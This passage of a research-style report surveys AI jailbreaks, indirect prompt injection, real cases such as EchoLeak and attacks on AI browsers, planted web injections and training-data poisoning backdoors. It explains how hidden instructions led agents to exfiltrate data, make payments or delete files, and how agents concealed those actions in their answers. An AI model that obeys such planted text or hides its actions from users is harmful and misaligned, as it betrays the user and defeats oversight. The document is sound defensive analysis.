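The cost saving is large and convincing, but the security gain is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four weaknesses, so luck may explain part of the difference. Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also came from earlier work, since Anthropic's comparison version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

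Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The small-then-larger design had passed the same test, but experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

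OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 also use activation classifiers and a second, slower check. On deliberately difficult test cases, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity conversations. Such filters have more trouble when defenders and attackers ask similar questions, as they often do in cybersecurity.

### Hours of expert work

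The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks companies' models with the companies' cooperation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team sending thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until it complied. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

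The time needed to override a model's rules has increased a great deal. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, by attacking both with requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times as much effort. Both attacks extracted answers at a similar rate, so the only improvement was in the effort required.

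That improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public contest. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

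The 2026 results are mostly about cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, the testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

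These figures cannot show whether defences improved between 2025 and 2026, because the clearest earlier comparison concerned biology. OpenAI has since reported progress in the model itself, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refusing 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model.

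### Whether attacker effort is enough protection

An attack that takes seven hours of expert work would probably deter a curious teenager. The institute expects novices to need far longer than its own staff. In the GPT-5.6 tests, its staff could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and they saw the filters' verdicts immediately. In earlier work with the institute, OpenAI also switched off some of its enforcement measures. An ordinary attacker lacks these advantages, and the company may restrict or suspend their account after repeated suspicious requests.

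But a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. Its finder can reuse it or publish it, and other people then need only copy it until the company notices and responds. The 10-minute result came from such a public attack. A well-funded group that wants help with a weapon is also unlikely to give up because finding a jailbreak takes a working day, or even a month.

Attackers can also choose which model to target. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by this method would cost at least $14,000. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's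 replies. The UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 shows that a model can resist fixed attacks and still be broken by a skilled person who adapts.

The value of a jailbreak also depends on what the unlocked model can do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a severity rating for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. The most important score measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools. Attackers' ability to choose an easier model therefore matters slightly less, since switching doesn't help if that model lacks the necessary skill. The problem remains, though, because all four models in FAR.AI's test were leading ones.

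The institute's more modest case for strong safeguards is that they can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. It calls this interval an adaptation buffer. The evidence supports that claim for the best-defended systems and the most closely watched subjects, but safeguards provide hardly any delay where a jailbreak takes 10 minutes.

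The buffer also depends on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without filters, and its developer cannot recall the copies. In late 2025 the institute cited estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap persists, even a perfect filter on a commercial model would delay a determined attacker by less than a year.

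## Instructions hidden in content an AI system reads

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that an AI system will read later, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file, and the model follows them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to break the rules. The attacker doesn't need an account with the product and never types anything into it.

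### From a hostile email to an ordinary summary

Suppose a stranger wants Ruth's lease, which shows her signature and bank details. An attack through her mail assistant could run like this:

1. The stranger sends Ruth an email that looks like a delivery notice. One paragraph addresses software rather than Ruth, and tells any assistant that reads it to mail the lease to an outside address.
2. Days later, Ruth asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. Her request is harmless and has nothing to do with sending documents.
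3. The model produces a tool call for the unread messages. The software fetches them and adds them to the context window, inside the tags for tool output.
4. The model computes its next tokens from the whole text. If it treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, it produces a tool call that searches for the lease and another that mails it. The software runs both, because the operator allowed the assistant to search and to send.
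5. The model then writes the summary. The hostile message appears in it as a delivery notice, and Ruth sees what she expected to see.

The mail server, the search tool and the sending tool all worked as designed. The error was in the fourth step, when the model treated a stranger's sentence as if Ruth or the operator had written it. Ye and colleagues measured this kind of role confusion with their probes.

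### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's authority misleads it into using that authority on their behalf. For example, an office print server may have permission to read every file on the network. If a visitor who isn't allowed to read the payroll asks for a printout of it, and the server checks only its own permissions, the visitor gets the payroll.

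Programmers can fix the print server by making it check the permissions of whoever sent the request. Applying the same fix to the mail assistant is harder. Its software can identify Ruth as the person who opened the session and the model as the source of the tool call, but it can't identify which sentence in the context window led the model to make that call. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

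A shop's website that looks up orders by surname illustrates his objection to the comparison with SQL injection. The site can send the database a command with a placeholder for the surname. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the surname, so nothing the customer types can change that structure.

The mail assistant's operator could also write a command with a gap in it, such as "summarise the following message". But the model has to interpret the message to summarise it, so it can't treat the message as an inert value. If the landlord asks for a reply by Friday, the model should recognise this as a request and report it without acting on it. The model uses the same computation to recognise the request and to determine whether to act on it. Tags around the message and training on how to rank sources make the right response more likely, but they don't fix the command's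 structure in advance as the database does.

David C is also wary of filters that block known hostile phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input has direct access to its tools. If the harm that could result is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice. He cites SQL injection as a precedent for what happens when designers don't take such precautions. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them, and a decade of breaches passed before safer defaults became normal.

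His argument applies to the model itself. The conventional software around it can still enforce firm limits, such as the cap on recipients mentioned earlier.

### Instructions in images and on screens

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and deciding where to click. They process any words on the screen, so an attacker can place instructions in an advertisement or a photograph. Because these instructions are ordinary readable writing, the attacker doesn't need the gradients and substitute models used to alter the logo described earlier. A filter that examines only a page's underlying text will miss words that appear only in an image.

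*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. It placed hostile instructions in pop-up advertisements, chat messages and emails, where an outsider could plausibly put them. The 306 test cases included malicious tasks such as deleting files and copying bank details from a document into a web form. Depending on the platform, the instructions succeeded in up to 51% of cases against agents that controlled a whole computer and up to 100% against agents confined to a browser.

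A person watching the screen would easily have noticed most of these messages. The test assumed that the user had handed over the task and stopped watching, which is the main reason for using such an agent. It made little difference whether the agent encountered the instruction early or late in the task. Agents complied more often when the malicious task resembled the user's own, and warnings in their standing instructions barely helped. These agents date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

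### A public competition in early 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to carry out attacks like the one on Ruth. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 distinct attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

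In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had a harmless task and the attacker had one place to insert text. The agent called tools in 18 scenarios, worked on program code in 15 and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker uses a fake marketing message to try to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

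The attackers had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing that anything was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment goal because users tend to read only the final answer, even when the product logs tool calls. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. The attack had to pass both checks in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the answer check in two.

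Participants attacked every model successfully, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By scenario type, the rate was 4.82% for tool calling, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the coding rate was lower because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely. More capable models weren't reliably safer across developers, but within Anthropic's Claude family the attack success rate fell as capability rose.

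Even a 0.5% success rate mattered because each attempt took little effort and participants could keep trying. They found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as attempts continued.

The published rates are also lower than the rate of harmful actions, because they count only attacks that the assistant's answer conceals. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the specified action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer concealed the attack in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5's answer did so in about a quarter of the cases where it took the action. In the remaining cases the answer revealed the attack, but a user like Ruth would have found out only after the assistant had sent her lease.

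### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

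They suggest that an attack strong enough to defeat good safety training exploits a weakness in how most models follow instructions, whereas a weak model is vulnerable to simpler tricks that don't work on others. Differences between participants could account for part of the pattern. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and they could refine an attack on one model before trying it on another. But a larger competition in 2025 found the same asymmetry, so it probably isn't specific to this competition. A tester who collects attacks from weak models and runs them on a strong one will therefore overestimate the strong model's security.

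### What the attackers knew

Competitors had several advantages over a stranger who emails Ruth. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. At the organisers' request, developers also switched off the filters that normally surround some of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single injected message.

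That description may be too reassuring. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) documents an earlier public challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant without seeing the model's output. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), they succeeded anyway. The grand prize winner pointed out that a real attacker would practise on their own account, where the output is visible. An attacker with more skill, time or computing power than the participants could also succeed more often.

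Most models ran with thinking switched off, so they answered without first generating reasoning. The organisers did this to be fair to models without a thinking mode. Three models kept it on, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst result. In the later transfer test, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it. This suggests that thinking provides a modest benefit, but it is one comparison on one model.

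The competition also ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent.

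### The larger competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, bigger contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The contest covered attacks by users as well as attacks through outside content.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
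| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Concealment from the user | Not required | Required in most scenarios |

In 2025, indirect attacks, which place text in a tool's output, succeeded 27.1% of the time, while direct attacks, which use the user's own messages, succeeded 5.7% of the time. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. Agents therefore seem to have been much easier to attack through tool output, though the two kinds of attack did not always share the same scenarios.

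The success rates for indirect injection, 27.1% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026, can't be compared directly because the first is per user session and the second is per attempt. Dividing the 2025 successes by the 2025 attempts gives about 3.4%, though that figure mixes direct and indirect attacks. The 2026 contest also used different scenarios and added the concealment requirement, which makes success harder.

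### Instructions that are legitimate or hostile depending on the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that most defences are wrong to define an injection as an instruction in a place where only data should be. Email contains many legitimate instructions, and people use assistants partly to deal with them. Suppose Ruth's landlord writes that she agreed by phone to the new rent, and asks for the signed form. If Ruth did agree and told her assistant to handle the lease, it should send the form. If she didn't, the same email is an attack. An assistant that ignores every such email avoids the attack but is much less useful.

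Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base this argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, using five facts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it may be shared. A doctor may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. They judge an agent's actions by the same five facts, with the terms set by what the user delegated to the agent. In this framework, many known injections work by misrepresenting one of these facts, such as who sent the request or what the user agreed to.

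Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails to test detectors that examine only the email. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which either claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act or made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This experiment supports the argument less than it first appears to. Neither version contained the override phrases that such detectors learn to find, and a detector trained on these pairs could probably learn to spot the claim of authority. But it would then also flag every honest email that mentions a real approval. The landlord's email is therefore the main evidence against detection from wording, because its words are the same whether or not the request is legitimate.

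Agents often misjudged what the user had delegated. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the false claim made little difference. In another test, with no attacker involved, a colleague's email asked for an action the user had approved and for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message 65% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user stated explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

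The general argument has a short mathematical form. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the requested action is right, and in the other an attacker has invented the justification. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability p in each:

share of attacks carried out = p

share of legitimate requests refused = 1 − p

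The share of these attacks that an agent carries out and the share of matching legitimate requests that it refuses always add up to 1. An agent that carries out only 5% of the attacks must therefore refuse 95% of the matching requests. Better training can change each share but not their sum.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such pairs exist in every product. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent an email, a database can confirm an approval, and the assistant can ask Ruth whether she agreed to the rent. Each check distinguishes some pairs that previously looked identical. The "always" in the title therefore depends on their further claim that attackers will keep finding statements that the available checks don't cover. This is plausible for an agent that deals with strangers, but they don't prove it.

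### Lower success rates and stronger attackers

Injection success rates have fallen a long way on several tests, which one might not expect if injection were undetectable in general. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for one benchmark that allowed attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was uneven, as GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only slightly lower than the 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5.

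*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people made these recorded attacks for other models, and the competition had already shown that such attacks transfer poorly to stronger ones.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether new attacks would do better. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutor. A model that refuses only dangerous actions gains no advantage in this test. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and receiving a score after every try. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

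| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

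Gemini 4 Argon looks secure against the weaker attacker but is plainly vulnerable to a copy of itself. The newer Gemini models did resist attacks much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but a low success rate applies only to the model and attacker tested. The researchers had disabled Google's protections outside the model, and a stranger emailing Ruth would receive no scores, unlike the attackers in the test. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different attacking model still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

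Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar gap with their email assistant. Their original emails made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised message in fewer than 1% of cases. When a second copy of the model revised the emails, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds each, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most of the successful emails made a stranger's claim look like the user's own words. The attacking copy could read the assistant's standing instructions. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

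Schneier on Security argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases. The two sets of experiments suggest which cases they might be able to block. Someone booking a tutor has plainly not asked for a blood pressure entry, so a good enough model could refuse every attack in Kurakin and colleagues' test. Training appears to be moving models in that direction. The landlord's email is harder because its text doesn't contain the deciding fact, which the assistant has to get from Ruth or from a record the landlord can't edit.

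## Attacks on AI assistants and browsers recorded since 2025

Competitions and benchmarks measure what attackers can do in a prepared scenario. Evidence of attacks on products in everyday use comes in three grades. The strongest is a confirmed loss by an actual victim, which shows that someone tried an attack and that it worked. A researcher's demonstration on a live product shows that an attack works, even if no criminal has tried it. Hostile content on the public web shows that someone is trying, but AI systems may have ignored it.

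Nearly all the published cases belong to the first two grades. Most of the reports come from security companies, which have the data to find such attacks and also sell protection against them.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and its demonstration is unusually well documented. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot resembles Ruth's mail assistant. When an employee asks a question, it fetches relevant material from the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds it to the context window. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a working attack that researchers at the security company Aim Security built in January 2025.

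The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Outsiders could not query Copilot, but Copilot would use mail from any sender to answer employees' questions. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on a link or an attachment. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the hostile email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many ordinary workplace subjects.

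The email's instructions made Copilot choose the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the web address of an image. When the browser displayed Copilot's answer, it automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email by itself. A stranger might still get Ruth's lease this way if the operator of her assistant removed its permission to send mail.

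Four protections failed along the way:

- A classifier that screens incoming text for injected prompts let the email through, because the instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common notation.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request.
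- Copilot normally refers to the sources of its answers, but it obeyed an instruction not to mention the email.

Ravia calls the main fault a scope violation, in which untrusted text from outside the organisation directs the model to use trusted data from inside it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. He also thinks such an email is inherently hard to detect, because its instructions could plausibly be meant for the employee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's criticism of detectors that judge only an email's wording also applies here.

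The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history, fetched documents, and details such as the employee's name and organisation. The context window didn't hold every file the employee had permission to open, but if the employee asked about a confidential project, Copilot might fetch that project's files and expose them.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and the two companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack before the fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on Aim's findings, reports that Microsoft began to strip the less common links and embedded images from incoming content, which closes particular routes by which data could leave the system.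 Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options restore a boundary between strangers and internal data, but Copilot then misses any useful information in those messages.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Ravia says the company confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft was probably well placed to check, because the leaked data would have passed through its own Teams service, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects what the flaw would let an attacker do, whether or not anyone has done it. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that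 the product was real but does not mean that there was a victim.

### AI browsers that carry data between websites

An AI browser contains an agent that can read pages, fill in forms and follow links for the user. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. A shopping site, for example, cannot read the bank balance displayed in the next tab. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks on several AI browsers whose agents had no equivalent restriction.

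Trail of Bits, a security firm, divides an AI browser system into four zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. The browsers' agents could move data between these zones with few controls. When an agent opened a page, the browser sent the site the user's cookies, which keep the user logged in. An attacker could therefore use instructions on a hostile page to make the agent open a second site as the user, read private information there, and send it to the attacker in a later web request. The attack did not require a security flaw in either website.

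The firm demonstrated several other attacks:

- The researchers sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram account. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages.
- A web page made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.
- The agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and sent it to the attacker.
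- A planted document led the agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

Many AI browsers also run weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome. An attacker could combine an injected instruction with a known browser flaw to take over the whole browser. Trail of Bits raised this risk but focused its research on the AI agents.

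Trail of Bits tested real products, whereas Cao and colleagues tested agents on imitation websites. But Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its findings show that the attacks were possible, not how reliably they worked. It also doesn't name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree when to publish a flaw. Users can't tell which products had these faults or whether the vendors have fixed them. The firm argues that the faults affect AI browsers broadly and recommends extending the same-origin policy to their agents. This argument is plausible because the cause is a shared design rather than a single programming error, but other researchers can't check it against the original products.

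Coding agents face similar attacks. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers described how they ran their own code on developers' machines by planting hostile material where the developers' agents would find it.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Google looked for such attacks outside the laboratory by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. A simple search for typical phrases mostly found articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people then reviewed the results. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

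Google published this percentage without the underlying counts. A rise from 100 cases to 132 would give the same figure as a rise from 100,000 to 132,000, so the percentage indicates growing interest but not how common the attacks are.

Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries, or advertisements for a business. Some site owners used injections to keep AI agents away, and one directed agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were designed to steal data, and others to make agents delete files. Google saw little sophistication in these last two groups, and few of the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

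That may partly reflect how Google searched. The first step looked for familiar phrases, such as text that addresses an AI directly, so it could miss attacks like EchoLeak, whose email did not mention AI. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. Google acknowledges it may have missed unusual injections, so the scan is better evidence about crude attacks on public pages than about skilled ones.

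*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the company's own monitoring data. The most common aim among the injections Unit 42 found was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). The third category, attempts to get past AI content moderation, is 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the accompanying chart. These figures don't measure how common injections are on the web.

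Unit 42 rates severity by what whoever wrote an injection seems to want, because defenders have little information about which injections succeed. One case it rates as critical is an instruction, hidden in a page's code, for an AI to delete its database. That instruction would do damage only if an agent read it, obeyed it and had permission to delete a database, so the number of critical cases is a better measure of what attackers intend than of the danger they pose.

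Unit 42's clearest example of criminal intent is a scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. This was a real attempt at fraud, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an AI ad reviewer in use.

The security company Forcepoint also searched live websites for phrases that suggest prompt injection. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten of the results. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one payload with complete instructions for a PayPal payment and another that steered agents towards a donation link. Several domains used the same templates, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

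The presence of these ten injections on live websites does not show that they work, although Forcepoint elsewhere calls them "working attacks". To show that an injection works, someone has to run an agent on the page and record what it does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had done this with two campaigns.

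The first campaign used a fake documentation page for a Python software library. In hidden text, the attacker told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment. The low price and the promised fix made the purchase look like part of the agent's task. Looking like part of the task also helped the attacks in Cao and colleagues' tests.

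In the second campaign, a website impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

Zscaler's tests are stronger evidence than a count of planted pages, because they show that some models would follow these instructions. But the payments took place in Zscaler's own test environment, so they weren't losses to victims.

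### Criminal tools and confirmed losses

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for subscriptions from about $150 a month (covered in July by Tarre, 2026, in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Some calendar programs add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it. If Ruth's assistant also summarised her calendar, it could read a stranger's instructions in an invitation she had not accepted.

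Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, examined samples of the tools' output, so the tools do exist. But an advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or that anyone has used it successfully. Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would process the instructions in one of the PDF samples, because of where the tool had placed them.

None of these companies' reports identifies a person or organisation that lost money or data to an indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint says the vast majority of reporting so far has come from research and speculation, with little from observed attacks. It suspects that criminals see no need to change their methods on a large scale while deceiving people still works so well. Apruzzese and colleagues found the same preference for familiar methods among fraudsters who run phishing websites.

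Some losses may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Participants in the 2026 injection competition often got an agent to take a harmful action and conceal it in its answer, and the EchoLeak attack kept Copilot from mentioning the malicious email. A company that discovers a leak may also prefer not to disclose it. Even if the wallet in the first campaign Zscaler reported had received a payment, it would be hard to tell whether an AI agent or a person had sent it, because the same site was also used to try to defraud human developers.

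Still, security companies have been looking for these attacks and have a commercial reason to publicise any victims they find. If losses had been common by mid-2026, their reports would probably include at least a few. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because newer agents can carry out harmful instructions more reliably and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

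## Planting data in a system's stores and extracting data from them

An injected email has no further effect once it leaves the context window. An attacker who wants a longer effect can plant data where the system keeps information, which is called poisoning. Ruth's mail assistant has four such stores:

| Store | Who can write to it | How long a planted item lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer, and indirectly anyone whose text enters the training data | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
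| Searchable documents | Ruth, and anyone who can share a file with her or send her mail | Until someone deletes the item |
| Memory of the user | The assistant, when Ruth or something it reads prompts it to save a fact | Until Ruth deletes the entry or it expires |
| Installed add-ons | The add-on's publisher, who can also change it through updates | Until Ruth or the operator removes it |

Attackers also try to extract data from these stores. An outsider can do this with hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak, but some methods need only an ordinary account and many questions.

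### About 250 documents in the training data

Developers train language models partly on public web text, so an attacker can publish documents that create a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

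Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption was wrong for the backdoors they tested. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount as well. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

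Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

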